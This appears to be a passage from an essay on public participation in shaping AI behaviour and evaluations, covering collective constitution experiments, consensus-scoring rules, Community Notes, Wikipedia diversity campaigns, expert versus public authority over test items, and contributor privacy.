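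*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, matching the US population on age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The organizers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones that training couldn't achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the final public list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own.

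A model trained on the public principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well in language and mathematics. The experiment compared only one public list with one company list, so the improvement may have come from the wording or emphasis of particular principles rather than from public participation itself.

The sample was also less representative than its quotas suggest. The organizers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. They expected little bias from this because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the other 42% may well have had different worries.

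Two years later, for *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions instead of voting on general principles. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's own rules. The company changed its rules in response to some of the disagreements, postponed other changes and rejected the rest. Participants had to read English, OpenAI chose the questions, and nobody asked the participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

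*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies have explored public input into AI behavior but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. OpenAI's changes are a partial exception, though the company still made the final decision.

The same participants also wrote scoring criteria, so of these projects, this one came closest to having a public panel write evaluations. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the participants' dominant views.

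One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted relevant Islamic context. The short version of the criteria includes neither preference, but it keeps a criterion about gender equality and another suggesting simple analogies.

In a follow-up with 982 people, the short and full versions predicted the crowd's overall rankings almost equally well (0.76 and 0.75, where chance is 0.50). Hitzig and colleagues take this to suggest that the short version preserves most of the signal. But the measure compares each version with the average ranking, which a small minority barely affects, so leaving out the minority's criteria could seriously disadvantage that group without lowering the score.

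The scoring formula also favors criteria that more people rated. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion rated by 16 people scores twice as high as one with the same average that only its author rated. Participants never saw the criteria others wrote, so each new criterion started with only its author's rating.

### Requiring agreement across groups

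Changing the acceptance rule can protect minorities without recruiting anyone new. Huang and colleagues didn't simply keep the most popular statements. They used software to sort participants into opinion groups according to their votes, and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = product over groups of (share of the group that agrees)

The software divided participants into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. Around 80% of all participants agree with it, but its score is the product of the two groups' support, 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. With two groups, a statement needs at least 72.3% support in each to pass.

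*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when people who rejected them use it. The formula partly addresses this objection by giving the smaller group something close to a veto, but it does little for minorities that the software doesn't identify as a group. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes.

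Community Notes, the system on the social network X for adding context to misleading posts, applies a similar idea to individual contributions. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's. The software estimates each volunteer's viewpoint from past ratings, and then explains a rating roughly as follows:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

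The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. X displays a note only if its helpfulness is high enough after the software removes that effect, so support from one side alone is rarely enough. As a result, roughly nine in ten proposed notes never appear.

The ordinary agreement filter kept the disputed reply about the missed tablet as a pass, because the eight raters without regular medicine all passed it and outnumbered the two who take several medicines. Group-aware consensus would score that verdict 1 × 0, or 0, and reject it, provided that the software had identified the two as a group. This veto would keep out an answer key that those two raters consider wrong, but the suite would lose the question instead of adopting their standard.

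Seeking agreement across groups works best when people on different sides can recognize the same good answer. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in chatbots. It reports that they produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria and reached over 70% consensus across the groups. A test suite for political bias would have little credibility if only one side accepted its criteria.

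### Wikipedia's recruitment campaigns

Wikipedia has tried for over a decade to attract more women and improve its coverage of them. Art+Feminism holds events where newcomers learn to edit together, and volunteers in the Women in Red project write missing biographies of women. Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón studied both campaigns in 2022 and found that the campaigns had added content about women that would otherwise have been missing, but had done less about structural biases that make women less visible on the site.

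Women's share of biographies rose only from 16.8% to 18.3% in three years, partly because the existing biographies of men hold the percentage down. If, hypothetically, the total number of biographies grew by 10% in that time, about a third of the new ones must have been about women. In a test suite that already has 100 coding items, the overall percentages would also be slow to reflect a change in new items, so its maintainers should look at the mix of new items as well as the total.

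More biographies of women don't necessarily mean more women editors, since experienced editors of either gender can write them. That may not matter if the aim is coverage. Similarly, a programmer with a good list of patients' questions could add many of them to an evaluation suite, but that leaves open whether the programmer should also decide what counts as a good answer.

### Who should decide what counts as harm

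Supporters of wider participation argue that people affected by a technology are best able to recognize its harms. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* gives the example of a network in Mexico that supports victims of domestic violence and needs to know whether a chatbot can counsel victims in Spanish. Researchers in California might not think of that test, and wouldn't know which answers could put a woman in danger if her husband reads her phone.

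Skeptics reply that many tests need expertise, and that members of a representative panel may never have thought about the subject. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse abstract principles without holding a considered view. *Apertus* (2025) reports a Swiss survey that fits this concern. Respondents overwhelmingly approved of an article on collective decision-making in a proposed AI charter, but ranked it among the less important of the 11 articles. The project still had a model rate answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter. Asking people about specific answers, as OpenAI did, should reduce the problem of unconsidered views, but it can't give those people medical knowledge.

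Representative panels can also leave out the people with the most at stake. About two in a thousand American adults are on dialysis, so a panel of 1,000 would include roughly two. Even if both explained why a chatbot's dietary advice was dangerous, the other 998 could outvote them.

Much of this dispute goes away if organizers decide item by item, because the two sides tend to have different kinds of question in mind.

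For factual items, experts should settle the answer. Whether a patient should take two blood pressure tablets after missing one doesn't depend on how many people think so. Patients are still the best source of the questions and their wording, and they can point out when a correct answer is impossible to follow.

The case for expertise is even stronger for technical items, such as whether a piece of code would break into a server. A layperson can't tell by reading the code, and publishing the details for a panel to discuss might help an attacker. The public has a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether a chatbot should refuse some legitimate security work to make attacks harder.

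Affected people have the strongest claim over *value-laden* items. In one ImpactBench example, a learner asks the chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course for them. The model passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options, and writing its own comparison isn't enough. Education researchers can say what tends to help people learn to make decisions, but they have no special authority over whether an adult who has already thought about the choice for a month deserves a straight answer. Models passed 56% of the suite's positive metrics on agency and purpose, and some users might prefer the models that failed.

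Many items mix facts with value judgments. In the pharmacist's rubric, the warning against a double dose is factual, but whether a chatbot should always send the patient to a doctor is partly a value judgment about caution, cost and inconvenience. She could set the first criterion herself and ask patients about the second. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) likewise proposes combining public will with expert intelligence.

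Organizers still have to sort the items, which gives them power. A company could call a question about offensive language "technical" and keep it away from the public, or a campaign group could call a question about vaccine safety a matter of values. Organizers should therefore publish each item with its label and let people challenge the label.

### What to record, and what it costs in privacy

Readers can't check any of this if a suite doesn't record who wrote it. Facebook Research's *Eval Factsheet*, a form for documenting evaluations, has a field for the organization or authors responsible, but that field gives little information about how they found contributors or who set the answers.

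Much of the missing information is about the process, so publishing it wouldn't identify anyone. Organizers could report where they advertised, what they paid, and the number of items submitted and accepted on each topic. They could also state which parts a language model wrote and whether experts, affected people or a panel decided the answers. Readers could then often tell whether a topic is missing because nobody submitted items on it or because reviewers rejected them.

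Information about individuals is more sensitive, and organizers should collect only what they will use. Knowing that a pharmacist wrote a medical answer key helps organizers check it, but knowing her age does not. Organizers need age bands, but not job titles, to find out whether older people are missing. Asking contributors for this information when they submit would reach far more of them than a later survey like OpenAssistant's.

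Removing names doesn't make such records anonymous. Twenty countries, four age bands and three options for gender give 240 possible combinations. A suite with 200 contributors would have fewer than one person per combination on average, so anyone who knew the contributors could identify many of them from a full table. Hamna and colleagues published only overall totals for their 15 question writers. Four were men, spread over three languages, so a breakdown by language would have shown at least one language with no more than one man.

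The risk is greatest when contributors draw on their own lives, as Samiksha asked them to. A question about contraception may be harmless in a public file, but not if the file also lists its author's village, age and marital status. Among victims of domestic violence, those whose knowledge would most improve a test also have the most to fear from being recorded as contributors.

Organizers can reduce the danger by storing personal details separately from the items, publishing totals for one characteristic at a time, and combining any group with fewer than, say, ten people. They should also hide the details from reviewers. Every question about personal details needs a "prefer not to say" option. If people at risk choose it most often, the published totals will understate how many of them took part, but organizers should accept that error rather than press people to answer.
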